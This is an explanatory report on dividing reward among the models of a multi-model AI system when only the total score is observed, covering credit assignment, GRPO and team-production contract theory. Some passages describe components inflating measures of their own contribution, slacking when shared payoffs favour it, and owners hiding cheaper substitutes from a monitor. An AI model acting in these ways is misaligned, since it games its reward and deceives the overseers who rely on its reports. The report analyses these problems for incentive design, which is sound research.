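# Rewarding the parts of a multi-model AI system when only the total output is scored

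## What does it mean to reward a model when only the whole system is scored?

Many AI products run on more than one model. In an ensemble, several models answer the same question and a program averages their answers or takes a vote. A weather app that averages the chance of rain from five forecasting models uses an ensemble. In a pipeline, the models act in turn, each working on the previous one's output. An app that translates phone calls may use one model to transcribe the speech, another to translate the text and a third to read the translation aloud. An agent team is a looser kind of pipeline whose members, usually large language models (programs trained to continue text), also exchange messages, call tools such as a search engine, and sometimes choose which member acts next. In this report, "component" means one model in any of these systems.

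The two designs overlap in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts agent teams into six overlapping forms. Some have an orchestrator that hands out tasks and collects the results, and some have a planner, an executor and a critic in fixed roles. Others are committees that argue until a resolver decides, or swarms of nearly identical agents that work in parallel before a last step merges their output, which is close to an ensemble. The teams can be large. The AI company Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.5 system coordinates up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps, though Zhang notes that nobody outside the company has reproduced this.

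Often people measure only the end result, such as whether it rained or whether the caller understood. That measure is the total score, and the person or program that computes it and hands out rewards is the monitor. Monitors rely on total scores partly because no one can verify the intermediate steps, or can verify them only by a stand-in measure. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for dividing up credit, Zhang (2026) examined 42 methods in full and found that 32 of them respond to this difficulty.

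The running example is a small system that answers factual questions with three components: a retriever that searches for relevant passages, a writer that drafts an answer from them, and a checker that compares the draft with the passages and corrects it. Together they answer 80% of questions correctly. The goal is to reward each component for its part in that 80%.

### Three things that go by the name of reward

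In training, a reward is a number used to update a model's weights, the adjustable values that determine how the model behaves. Suppose the checker's reward is 1 when the system's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The training program then changes the checker's weights to make its behaviour in successful runs more likely. This selection of behaviour does not require the checker to represent the reward or to prefer more of it.

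A reward can also be a sentence in a prompt. For example, a developer might tell three models that their team earns ten points for each right answer and that they share the points. This doesn't change the models' weights. It affects their behavior only to the extent that earlier training has made them respond to such statements, so experiments are needed to determine the size of the effect and even its direction.

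The third kind of reward is money, paid to a component's owner, the firm that built or hosts it. If three companies supply the retriever, the writer and the checker, the system's operator has to divide the revenue among them. Each owner decides how large a model to run and for how long, and pays its own computing bill, so the economics of team pay applies almost directly.

What carries over to the other two cases depends largely on whether effort is a burden to the component itself. Holmstrom (1979), in a model of one employer and one worker, wrote the worker's satisfaction as U(w) − V(a), the benefit of the wage w minus the burden of the effort a, which grows with effort. The two conflict because effort helps the employer but hurts the worker. For an AI component, effort means any action that improves the output but uses additional resources, such as extra computation or a further check.

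The conflict becomes hard to manage when the effort is a hidden action, a choice that affects the total score but the operator does not see. Suppose the checker's owner could run a second check on every answer, which would cost 2 cents and add 3 cents to the value of the system's output. The check is worth running, but if the three owners split the value equally, the checker's owner receives 1 cent for spending 2 and does better by skipping it. The operator sees a slightly lower total and cannot tell whether a check was skipped or the questions were hard. This is called free-riding, which means contributing less because the work of others also earns one's own reward.

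The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the classic account of team production in 1972 to explain why firms exist. When people produce something jointly, they argued, it may cost so much to find out what each person added that an employer will measure effort instead. Whoever measures effort also needs a motive, so their answer was to give a central agent the residual claim, the right to keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. In *Monitoring in Teams*, Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2011) studied this theory in the laboratory, modelling monitoring as a device that turns a dilemma with strong incentives to free-ride into a task in which each member gains privately by contributing.

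A later reply, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, distinguishes two obstacles to measuring how much each member adds to the output. The practical obstacle is that measurement is expensive. The fundamental one arises when members' inputs reinforce each other, which may well be true of the running example. If the system gets no answers right without both the writer and the passages, even careful measurement can't determine how much of the 80% belongs to each. A monitor can still adopt a convention for dividing it, but that choice needs to be justified.

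*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) formally states the pay problem as how to compensate team members who see the total output but not one another's effort. Holmström's theorem on what splitting the total can and cannot achieve applies to this setting.

A training signal need not penalize a component for its own effort. If all three components receive only the total score as their reward, whatever raises one reward raises the other two, and no component gains by doing less. A developer can add a penalty, for instance by subtracting from a component's own reward for each tool call or each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. A prompt can also attach a penalty to each check. Results about free-riding, and about the best formula for paying out of the total, therefore apply to owners and to components that bear such penalties, but they give no reason to expect a component to slack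 when its effort isn't penalized.

Several other difficulties remain even when a component loses nothing by making an effort. Working out who contributed what is hard even if every component does all it can. The behaviour of an ensemble trained on its combined prediction follows from the training rule alone. If a component's reward depends on a measure of its own contribution, inflating that measure can raise its reward. A trained component may also end up contributing very little because the others make up for its mistakes. The total score then hardly varies with what the component does, so it provides almost no signal for training it.

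### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, an action may be a single token or a whole reply. The policy acts and receives a reward, and the training program then raises or lowers that action's probability. The size of the change depends on the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than expected. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected reward after taking action a in situation s, and V is the expected reward from that situation before the choice. Subtracting V keeps the program from giving an action much credit for success on a question that the system would have got right anyway. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts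 instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns token by token to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which judges a response as a whole and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

Estimating V usually takes a second trained model. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, does without one, and *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a widely used algorithm for training language models. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project to improve mathematical reasoning. The training program samples several attempts at the same task (64 per question in that project), scores each one, and treats the group's average as the expected result. The advantage of attempt i is then

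A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the question-answering system attempts one question ten times and gets it right eight times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −2. If all ten attempts succeed or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't indicate how to change the weights, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

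The simplest way to train all three components is to give each one the advantage of the whole attempt. In a wrong attempt, the retriever, the writer and the checker all receive −2. If the retriever found the right passage and the writer drafted a correct answer, but the checker changed it to a wrong one, the update still makes the retriever's good search less likely. Over many attempts, such errors tend to cancel out, because good searches occur more often in right attempts than in wrong ones. The shared score therefore carries information about each component, mixed with a lot of noise from the others.

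Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each component, or each of its actions, contributed to the result. Marvin Minsky stated it in 1961, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but a program makes a vast number of internal decisions along the way, and Minsky asked how to distribute the credit among them. If a task involves a million decisions, one could give each a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this workable only where the decisions are largely independent, and he considered machines whose decisions are independent in this way weak problem-solvers. He also cited a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction programs by reinforcing individual instructions whenever the whole program succeeded. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance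 would have. Minsky's explanation was that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, rather than to individual instructions.

Minsky's machines had no interests, so his problem was one of information. Alchian and Demsetz wrote about people, who know how much work they did and may prefer to do less, which creates a problem of incentives. A multi-model system can have both problems, most obviously when separate firms own and train the components.

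Today's systems make the information problem worse because their runs are longer. A single model's reasoning on a mathematics problem runs from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, according to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, while an agent that works with tools may take 10 to 100 turns or more and often passes 100,000 tokens. GRPO in its basic form gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so dozens of sound actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 get the same penalty as the call itself. Zhang's survey of agent teams argues informally, without a proof or a rate, that when a team shares one final reward and every action gets equal credit, the signal for any single action becomes harder to tell from noise as the record grows longer.

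### Four levels of access

How well a monitor can handle either problem depends on what it can see and do besides reading the total score. Its access can be divided into four levels, each adding an ability to the one before.

1. Totals only. The monitor sees the score of the whole system and nothing else. In the running example it knows that 80% of the answers are right.

2. Switching. The monitor can also turn components off, or put a simple default in their place, and score what remains. It could run the question-answering system without the checker and see how far the 80% falls. Three components allow eight combinations of on and off; twenty allow more than a million.

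3. Replay. The monitor can also restart a recorded run from any point, change one action and let the rest play out. It needs a trace for this, the full record of messages, tool results and routing decisions in one run. It could take a question that the system got wrong, go back to the moment before the checker's correction, and try a different correction on the same draft.

4. Inspection. The monitor can also read each component's work and judge it directly. It could ask whether the retriever's passages were relevant, or whether the checker's objection was sound.

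Zhang distinguishes three operations in replay: feeding the old text back into a model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment, such as the files or web pages that the agents had altered. Comparing two actions isolates their effect when both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions, which a text log alone does not guarantee.

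Inspection relies on a judge that can be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that judging the steps helps. GRPO with a reward for each reasoning step did better on two mathematics benchmarks than GRPO with a reward at the end of each answer. However, that experiment trained one model on problems with checkable answers, and the step scores came from another trained model. Zhang treats scores from such judges as stand-ins for a component's causal contribution until someone has calibrated them against actual interventions.

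Real monitors do not always gain these powers in order. A developer that trains all three components on its own machines can have every power on the list. An operator that rents them from three companies can read the passages, the draft and the corrections, and can stop calling any of the components, but it cannot restore a rented model's internal state. Reading a component's output also does not reveal everything its owner did. If the checker's owner quietly substitutes a cheaper model, the operator still receives a plausible-looking check.

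## Can any split of the total make every component do its best?

An operator that cannot see which model the checker's owner ran can still choose the formula that turns the total score into payments. A formula that sets each component's reward from the total score alone is called a sharing rule. An equal three-way split is one example, and it made skipping a worthwhile check the better choice for the checker's owner. Other rules could favour one owner or hold back a bonus until the total reaches some level. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proves that, under fairly ordinary conditions, no sharing rule leads every owner to make the best effort if the payments always add up to exactly the value produced, a condition called budget balance.

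### Why the slopes cannot all be one

Suppose component i makes effort e_i, which costs its owner c_i(e_i), and the system's output is worth y. The owner receives s_i(y) and pays for the effort out of it. The efficient efforts maximize the surplus, which is y minus everyone's costs. The theorem assumes that more effort always raises y, that neither y nor the costs have jumps or kinks, and that the efficient solution needs some effort from every component.

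Efficiency requires each component to raise its effort until the last unit adds to the output exactly what it costs:

∂y/∂e_i = c_i′(e_i).

The owner, however, weighs the cost against its own payment and stops where

s_i′(y) · ∂y/∂e_i = c_i′(e_i).

Here s_i′(y) is the slope of owner i's payment, the part of one more dollar of output that goes to that owner. The two equations agree only if the slope is 1, so every owner has to receive the whole of the last dollar. But if the payments always add up to y, their slopes add up to 1, so two or more owners cannot all have a slope of 1. At least one owner therefore gains by departing from the efficient effort. This means the efficient efforts are not a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone.

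Suppose a fourth firm supplies a model that rewrites each question before the search. The output in dollars is the sum of the four firms' efforts, and an effort of e costs a firm e²/2 dollars. The marginal benefit of effort is always $1 and its marginal cost is e dollars, so the efficient effort is 1 per firm. Output is then $4, total cost is $2 and the surplus is $2. Under equal shares, each firm receives only 25 cents of each extra dollar, so it stops at an effort of 1/4. Output falls to $1 and the surplus to $0.875.

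All four owners would prefer the efficient outcome, which leaves each with 50 cents instead of about 22. But that outcome does not last, because an owner that drops to 1/4 while the others stay at 1 ends up with 78 cents.

Border calls the argument from slopes a "fake proof" because it covers only rules that have a slope, and a rule with sudden jumps might escape it. The full proof relies on the fact that nobody can tell who caused a shortfall. Suppose the total in the example is $3.99 instead of $4. Any of the four owners could have caused this by cutting effort from 1 to 0.99, which saves just under a cent. To deter all four, the rule has to take at least that much from each, or nearly 4 cents in all. But output fell by only 1 cent, and under budget balance total payments can fall by no more than that, so the rule cannot deter all four. This proof also covers rules with jumps, because it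 compares only two levels of output.

Fixed but unequal shares do worse than equal ones in this example, as long as they are all positive. An owner with share a makes an effort of a, so the output is always $1. Each extra unit of an owner's effort costs more than the last, so the total cost is lowest when the work is spread evenly. According to Iwata's *Team production and constant share*, fixed shares can sustain any performance that a more elaborate balanced rule can.

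### Paying everyone or no one

The theorem does not apply if the operator can sometimes pay out less than the output is worth. In Border's version, owner i receives a fixed sum b_i if the total reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. Each sum must exceed the cost of that owner's efficient effort, and the sums together cannot exceed the efficient output.

In the example, the operator could pay each owner $1 if the total reaches $4. If the other three make an effort of 1, the fourth owner clears 50 cents by doing the same. Less effort would lose the dollar, and more would add to the owner's costs without raising the payment. Full effort is therefore an equilibrium. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) attributes this to the jump in the payments, which makes every member of the team decisive.

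It is also an equilibrium for nobody to work, because an owner working alone would need an effort of 4, at a cost of $8, to earn its dollar. In other equilibria, the owners work unequally. For example, efforts of 1.4, 1.4, 1.2 and 0 also reach the target, and each of the three working owners spends less than the dollar it would lose by stopping. The fourth gets its dollar without working, and the surplus falls to $1.32. The operator can rule out most of these unequal equilibria by paying each owner only slightly more than 50 cents, because no owner would then make an effort much above 1 to cover for another. The equilibrium in which nobody works would remain.

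The rule also needs someone outside the team to claim the forfeited money. If the total comes to $3.99, the owners must give up all of it, but they would rather tear up the agreement and share the money. The outsider therefore needs a reason to insist on the claim. Holmström saw this as a new role for the head of a firm. In Alchian and Demsetz's theory that person monitors the workers, but here they only have to administer a scheme whose payments don't always add up to the total. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, remarks that a charity could be the outsider. He also sees two weaknesses in the theory. It assumes that the partners will really give up their property, and actual partnerships generally share the whole profit among themselves.

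The outsider may also prefer failure, because whoever collects the forfeited output gains when the team falls short (Rasmusen 1987, *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*). In a multi-model system, the operator is the natural outsider because customers pay it first. An operator that scores the answers itself would have a motive to mark them down, or to collude with one owner by paying that owner to miss the target.

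One of the four owners could take the outsider's place, but it would then do no work of its own. Suppose the fourth owner receives the entire output if it is below $3, and the other three split it equally if it is $3 or more. The payments always add up to the output. The three each make an effort of 1, the fourth makes none, and the surplus is $1.50, well above the $0.875 from equal shares but short of $2. (Fixed shares of 1, 1, 1 and −2 lead to the same efforts, which is why this is consistent with Iwata's result.) But the fourth owner could gain almost $3 by spoiling the others' work just enough to bring the output below $3.

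Noise is a bigger problem for the all-or-nothing rule. Real scores vary with question difficulty, so suppose luck raises or lowers the total by up to $1, with every amount in that range equally likely. When everyone makes full effort, the total reaches $4 only half the time. An owner that cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9 lowers this chance by five percentage points. It loses 5 cents in expected pay but saves 9.5 cents in computing, so full effort is no longer an equilibrium. According to Rasmusen's textbook, the rule relies on a jump in pay at the target, and both randomness and uncertainty about where the target lies smooth out that jump.

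The operator could double the bonus to $2, so that the same cut would lower expected pay by 10 cents. It would owe $8 whenever the total reached $4 and nothing otherwise. Its payments would match the output on average but almost never on a given occasion. *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1998) proves that matching on average is enough to sustain efficient efforts in a broad class of teams with random output, if an outside party covers the differences.

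### Balanced rules that do work

Holmström's assumptions exclude many teams, and later work found balanced rules for some of them. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and Nearly-Efficient Partnerships*, gave the exact condition for a team without noise. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, restates it. For any output y, let e_i(y) be the effort with which component i alone could have brought the total to y while the others did their best. A balanced rule can sustain the efficient efforts if and only if, for every y,

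y − Σ c_i(e_i(y)) ≤ y* − Σ c_i(e_i*),

where the stars mark the efficient values. The left side is the surplus the team would have if every suspect had saved the cost of the effort in question. In the four-component example, y = $3.99 gives about $2.03 on the left against $2 on the right, so the condition fails.

A split can usually make every owner do their best when each has only a few options. For example, say the owners of the retriever, the writer and the checker can each either do the full job or skip a step, and the three skips would lower the total by 5, 4 and 3 cents. The operator can then tell from the size of the shortfall who skipped a step, and can give that owner's pay to the other two. Even if two of the skips had the same effect, the operator would know that the third owner wasn't responsible and could give that owner the money the other two forfeit. A balanced rule can punish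 a shortfall as long as at least one owner is known not to have caused it. In the smooth case, any owner could have caused any small shortfall, so the operator can't rule anyone out.

The condition also holds when output depends only on the lowest effort among the components, which economists call a Leontief technology. Suppose the output in dollars is four times the lowest of the four efforts, with the same costs as before. The efficient effort is again 1 each, for an output of $4 and a surplus of $2, but this time an equal split sustains it. An owner that cuts its effort slightly lowers the total by four times the cut, so its quarter share falls by the amount of the cut. A pipeline in which one bad stage ruins the answer comes close to this case. Such heavy dependence between components makes it easy to motivate their owners, even though it also makes it hardest to say how much of the output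 each component produced. However, any lower effort common to all four is also an equilibrium, since no owner can raise the total alone.

For smooth teams, Legros and Matthews showed that a balanced rule can come close to efficiency if one member occasionally makes an inefficient effort at random. Suppose a team has two members, the same costs as before, and an output equal to the sum of their efforts. In 99% of runs owner A makes an effort of 1, and in the other 1% it makes none. Owner B is supposed to make an effort of 1 every time. If B does so, the total is either $2 or $1. B's effort alone would bring the total to $1, so a lower total means that B cut its effort, and the rule can make B pay A a fine. For totals from $1 to $2, the rule covers A's costs and adds a fixed sum, so A is equally well off whichever effort it makes.

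The expected surplus in this scheme is 99.5 cents out of a possible $1, and B never pays the fine as long as it does its job. But shirking by B would be detected in only one run in a hundred, so deterring it takes a penalty of about $25 in a system whose output is worth at most $2. If A held back in one run in a thousand, the surplus would be even closer to $1, but the penalty would have to be about $250. Legros and Matthews found that the only limit on how close the partners can get to the full surplus is the liability they can bear.

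Miller avoids large fines by letting one partner see what another does. With three or more partners, this is enough to sustain full efficiency with balanced payments that are never negative. Suppose the checker's owner can verify the writer's work but not the retriever's. If the total falls short, the writer's owner gets nothing if the checker's owner reports that the writer's owner slacked, and the retriever's owner gets nothing if the checker's owner reports no problem. The checker's owner can never raise its own pay by lying. The scheme relies on this report as well as the total, but the operator doesn't need to see the work itself.

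When the output is random, a low total doesn't prove that anyone slacked, but the pattern of outcomes may still suggest which member did. Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, found the exact condition for a balanced rule in this case. In d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's formulation, the rule fails only if each member could depart from its effort in some way, possibly a combination of several, that would change the odds of every outcome identically whoever did it, and these departures would bring a gain overall. If slacking by the retriever's owner mostly caused a few disastrous answers, while slacking by the writer's owner caused many mediocre ones, the operator could move money between them depending on which pattern appeared.

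A score of right or wrong is the worst case, because all slacking affects it in the same way, by making right answers less likely. Scoring a thousand questions instead of one doesn't help if all owners can vary how much they slack, since any of them could then cause the same small drop in the success rate. Repetition doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a partnership with noisy output in which every equilibrium stays a fixed distance from full efficiency, however little the partners discount the future, as long as they discount it at all.

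Rasmusen's 1987 article drops a different assumption, that the members care only about their average pay. If they also dislike risk, a lottery can serve as the punishment. Under his "scapegoat" contract, when the total is low, one randomly chosen member loses everything it can lose and the others share the proceeds. Under the "massacre" contract, everyone except one random winner loses. Both contracts balance the budget, and both can sustain efficient effort if the members are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose. Among contracts that treat identical members alike, the massacre contract works whenever any balanced one does, because it is the riskiest. Lotteries like these are probably of little use for multi-model systems, because a company that serves millions of queries has little reason to fear a lottery over the revenue from one of them.

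### When does an AI system have a budget to balance?

All of these results are about dividing something scarce. A dollar paid to the retriever's owner cannot also go to the checker's owner. But a training program can reward each of the four components with the full total of 4 instead of a share of 1. The slopes then don't have to add up to 1, so the contradiction in Holmström's proof disappears. This is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, since Holmström and those who extended his result were writing about money.

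The inference holds even if the developer penalises effort. Suppose each component's reward is the whole total minus a penalty for its own effort, y − e_i²/2. Extra effort raises the total, which the component receives in full, at a rate of 1 and raises the penalty at a rate of e_i, so an effort of 1 is best for each component whatever the others do. The result is weaker when the components depend on one another. The efficient efforts are still an equilibrium, because any change in one component's effort that raised its reward would also raise the surplus, which is already at its maximum. But if the lowest effort sets the output, zero effort from every component is also an equilibrium, and training could get stuck there.

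A developer can bring the problem back by dividing the reward. Dividing the total by four usually changes nothing if there is no penalty for effort. In GRPO, for example, the factor of four cancels out of the advantage. But if the developer also subtracts the full penalty for effort, each component gains a quarter of what its effort adds and bears the whole penalty. Its best effort is then 1/4 again, as it was for the owners under equal shares.

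Separate owners cannot all receive the whole total so easily. Paying $4 to each of four owners would cost the operator $16 for an output worth $4. The operator could recover the difference by charging each owner a fixed fee of $3, which leaves each with y − 3 and a slope of 1. This needs no target, and noise does not weaken the incentive if the owners care only about their average pay. But it still breaks the budget, because each dollar of lost output lowers the operator's payments by $4 and leaves the operator $3 ahead. If the output falls below $3, the owners have to pay in.

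A developer who states incentives in a prompt can tell every model that it earns all ten of the team's points, or that the team will divide them, because the supply of points is unlimited. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, chose to divide the reward in order to recreate Holmström's problem for language models. He starts from the observation that verifying a claim or flagging a risk uses tokens, time and computation, while the benefit often goes to another agent. In his two-agent test, team success is worth 1 in total, and an agent can secure it by giving up a private reward of 0.35 and paying a fee to look up a fact that its partner needs. The team gains from the look-up if the fee is below 0.65, but an agent that receives half the value of success gains only if the fee is below 0.15. Between those two fees, the stated payoffs favour slacking because the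 agents' shares add up to one. If each agent were credited with the full value of success, it would gain from the look-up whenever the team did.

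## What is the best payment rule that uses only the total?

Holmström's theorem assumes a balanced budget, so it doesn't apply to an operator that can keep part of the revenue or charge the owners fees. The best rule for such an operator leaves it the most money after paying everyone, even if the owners then make less effort than would be efficient. That rule depends largely on whether the operator can make an owner pay in.

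### When owners can pay a fee

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, assumes that it can. His team has n identical components. Component i makes an effort e_i at a cost of c·e_i²/2, and each unit of effort produces output that sells for q. The operator sees none of the efforts, only the signal

y = e_1 + … + e_n + noise.

The noise has mean zero and variance G(n)σ², where σ² is the general uncertainty of measurement and G(n) is how it grows with team size n. Ray assumes that G(n) grows faster than n, because larger teams are harder to assess. Each owner receives a fixed sum, a, plus b times the signal. If a is negative, it is a fee.

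Ray also assumes that the owners dislike risk. They value an uncertain payment at its average minus r/2 times its variance, so r measures how much they dislike risk. Each owner therefore chooses its effort to maximize

a + b·E[y] − (r/2)·b²·G(n)σ² − c·e_i²/2,

where E[y] is the average signal. One more unit of effort adds b to the owner's average pay and c·e_i to its cost, so the owner stops at e_i = b/c. This is the best effort whatever the other owners do.

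The operator sets a so that each owner is just willing to take part. In this way it ends up paying for the owners' effort and for the risk they bear, and from each component it keeps

q·b/c − b²/(2c) − (r/2)·b²·G(n)σ².

A larger bonus brings more effort but exposes the owners to more risk. The best compromise is

b = q / (1 + r·c·G(n)·σ²).

In this model, risk is the only reason to offer a bonus below q. With r = 0, the bonus would be q, and each owner would receive the full value of its last unit of effort, as in the scheme where every owner pays a fixed fee and collects the whole total.

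The operator can also choose the size of the team. Its total profit is n·q·b/(2c), so adding a component brings in another worker but weakens everyone's bonus by making the signal noisier. Profit is highest where

n·G′(n) − G(n) = 1/(r·c·σ²).

Suppose G(n) = n². The condition becomes n² = 1/(rcσ²), so if rcσ² is 1/16, the best team has four components and the bonus is q/2. If the variance of the noise quadruples, rcσ² rises to 1/4 and the best team shrinks to two, but the bonus is still q/2. If the operator had to keep all four components, it would cut the bonus to q/5 and earn 20% less than with a team of two.

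Ray proves that the best bonus stays the same as noise changes if and only if G is a power function, G(n) = A·n^γ with γ above 1, in which case the bonus is q(γ − 1)/γ. For the other shapes his assumptions allow, changing the team size only softens the effect of noise on the bonus. For example, with G(n) = eⁿ − 1 and a best team of two, quadrupling the noise lowers the best bonus from 0.57q to 0.44q when the operator can adjust the team (treating n as continuous), and to 0.25q when it can't.

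Suppose there are four owners and q and c are both 1, as in the earlier example, with G(n) = n² and rcσ² = 1/16. Each owner receives 50 cents for every dollar of the signal and makes an effort of 1/2, so the average output is $2. Each owner's bonus averages $1, of which 25 cents covers its effort and risk. The operator charges the other 75 cents as a fee and makes an average profit of $1. The four bonuses add up to $2 for each extra dollar of output, which the operator can afford only because it collects the fees. The fees therefore remove the free-riding that comes from dividing a total, but an operator that computes the signal itself would still gain by understating it.

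### Paying a supervisor out of the same total

Ray then adds a supervisor, another AI agent that spends resources on making the signal more precise. If it buys m units of monitoring at a price of k each, the variance of the noise falls to G(n)σ²/m. The operator can't see m either, so it pays the supervisor a fixed sum plus β times the same signal. Monitoring doesn't raise the supervisor's average pay. The supervisor monitors because a more precise signal makes its own pay less variable, and the operator then also has less risk to compensate the other owners for. The operator does best with β = b·√(n/2), and the components' bonus becomes

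b = q − 2cσ·√(r·k·G(n)/n).

In the dollar example, suppose a unit of monitoring costs 1/16 of a dollar. The best team grows from four components to 16, and their bonus stays at 50 cents. The supervisor's bonus is about $1.41 for every dollar of the signal, the supervisor spends $1 on monitoring, and the operator's profit doubles to $2. If the variance of the noise then quadruples, the best supervised team shrinks to four components, the supervisor's bonus falls by half, and the operator's profit falls to 50 cents, the same as with an unsupervised team of two. The supervisor's bonus falls because the operator does better to cut the team when measurement is noisier, and a smaller team needs less monitoring.

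With these functions, profit is proportional to 1/(c³k), so lowering the supervisor's cost raises profit more when the components are efficient. This is why Ray recommends matching the best supervisors with the best workers.

Almost all of this depends on risk aversion. If r were zero, profit would rise with every added component, so there would be no best team size, and the supervisor would not monitor at all. Ray defends the assumption by arguing that a very low payoff may use up an agent's budget and make it shut down. He also suggests reading r as a preference for safety. The first argument may fit a small firm that depends on a few contracts. It fits large companies less well, for the same reason that lotteries over pay would hardly deter them. A training program that maximizes average reward is not risk-averse unless the developer makes it so.

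The result also depends on the components being identical. An operator can vary n freely in an ensemble or a swarm of similar agents, but can't respond to noise by removing the retriever from a question-answering pipeline. Ray accepts that the bonus may not stay exactly constant when components differ, but conjectures that the operator should still use a smaller team when there is more noise. The result also requires noise to grow faster than the team. If each component added an independent error of the same size, the variance would grow in proportion to n, and the operator could always gain by adding another component. Ray's simulations plot the model's formulas, so they don't test how actual AI agents respond to such contracts.

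### When nobody can be charged

The fees in these contracts can be large. In the supervised team of 16, each owner would have to pay in $3.75 and the supervisor about $9.31, although the system's average output is $8. Owners may refuse such terms or lack the money. The condition that every payment must be zero or more is called limited liability. It completely changes the best rule for paying owners, but has little meaning in training with GRPO, where adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

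Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, study limited liability in a system that either succeeds or fails. Success is worth $1 to the operator and failure is worth nothing. Each component either works, at a cost of c_i, or does nothing, and f(S) is the probability of success when the components in the set S work. The operator does best to pay nothing after a failure and to give component i a share α_i of the dollar after a success. The component collects this share whether or not it worked, so working pays only if

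α_i·f(S) − c_i ≥ α_i·f(S without i).

The smallest share that will do is therefore

α_i = c_i / f(i | S without i),

where f(i | S without i) is the amount by which component i raises the probability of success when the rest of S works. The operator keeps f(S) times whatever the shares leave of the dollar.

Suppose the operator can send each question to two retrievers owned by different firms. The system answers correctly 80% of the time if both search properly, 50% if only one does, and never if neither does. When both work, each adds 0.3 to the probability of success. If a proper search costs 6 cents, each firm needs a share of 0.06/0.3 = 0.2 to make searching worthwhile. In 80% of cases the operator then keeps 60% of the dollar a correct answer is worth, which averages 48 cents per question. With one retriever, the share is 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 and the operator keeps 44 cents, so it hires both.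 If a search costs 9 cents, the operator keeps 32 cents with two retrievers and 41 cents with one, so it hires only one. But the second retriever would add 30 cents of value for 9 cents of cost, so leaving it out reduces the surplus from 62 cents to 41.

The operator leaves out the second retriever because, with two, each could earn money without searching. When searching costs 9 cents, each of two retrievers needs a share of 0.3. A retriever that didn't search would still collect 15 cents on average, because the other one succeeds half the time, so the operator has to leave each firm at least that much profit. A lone retriever can't earn anything from another firm's work, so the operator only has to cover its cost. If the operator could charge each firm a fee of 15 cents, it would hire both and keep the full 62 cents.

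Each share is just large enough to make the component put in effort, so it doesn't measure how much the component contributes. If two components have the same cost of effort, the one that adds less to the probability of success needs the larger share, because withholding effort would reduce its expected payment by less at any given share.

The best rule can also give identical components very unequal shares when effort is a matter of degree. *Optimizing Contracts in Principal-Agent Team Production* (Zuo, 2024) gives an example in which the output is 1.5·(a_1^(2/3) + a_2^(2/3)), where a_1 and a_2 are the efforts and also their costs. The operator keeps the most, 0.22, by giving one component two thirds of the output and the other nothing. This is twice as much as it could keep with equal shares. Each component's output rises with the square of its share, so concentrating the pay produces more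 output than spreading it. If the output is instead 3·a_1^(1/3)·a_2^(1/3), which is zero unless both components work, the best rule gives each component a third and leaves a third for the operator.

### Choosing whom to pay

The operator can compare every possible team by hand when there are two components, but not when there are twenty. Even if a team raises the probability of success, the operator may be worse off after paying everyone. Dütting and colleagues study how close a practical algorithm can come to finding the best team, which depends on how the components' contributions combine.

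If the contributions add up, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no fast method is known or expected. But an algorithm can get as close to the optimum as the operator likes in a reasonable time. If returns diminish, so that each component adds less the more others are working, an algorithm that only looks up values of f can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best profit, however many components there are. That guarantee may be weak, since the fraction is 1/128 in the simplified proof that the paper gives first. The paper also constructs cases in which no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within about 3% of the optimum.

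The guarantee does not hold for the broader class of subadditive functions f, for which two groups working together never achieve more than the sum of what they would achieve separately. For these functions, the operator's profit may be smaller than the best by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of components.

For components that reinforce one another, as the stages of a pipeline usually do, Dütting and colleagues cite a later proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. But a method from 2006 efficiently finds the best contract for a simple kind of pipeline, in which each stage succeeds or fails at its own task and the system succeeds only when all of them do.

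An operator also has to know f to use any of these algorithms. The payments depend only on the total, but setting them requires knowing the team's success rate when each member in turn slacks. Switching a component off and scoring the rest only approximates this, because a component's owner who wanted to save money would probably run a cheaper model rather than send nothing.

### Ruling out the outcome in which nobody works

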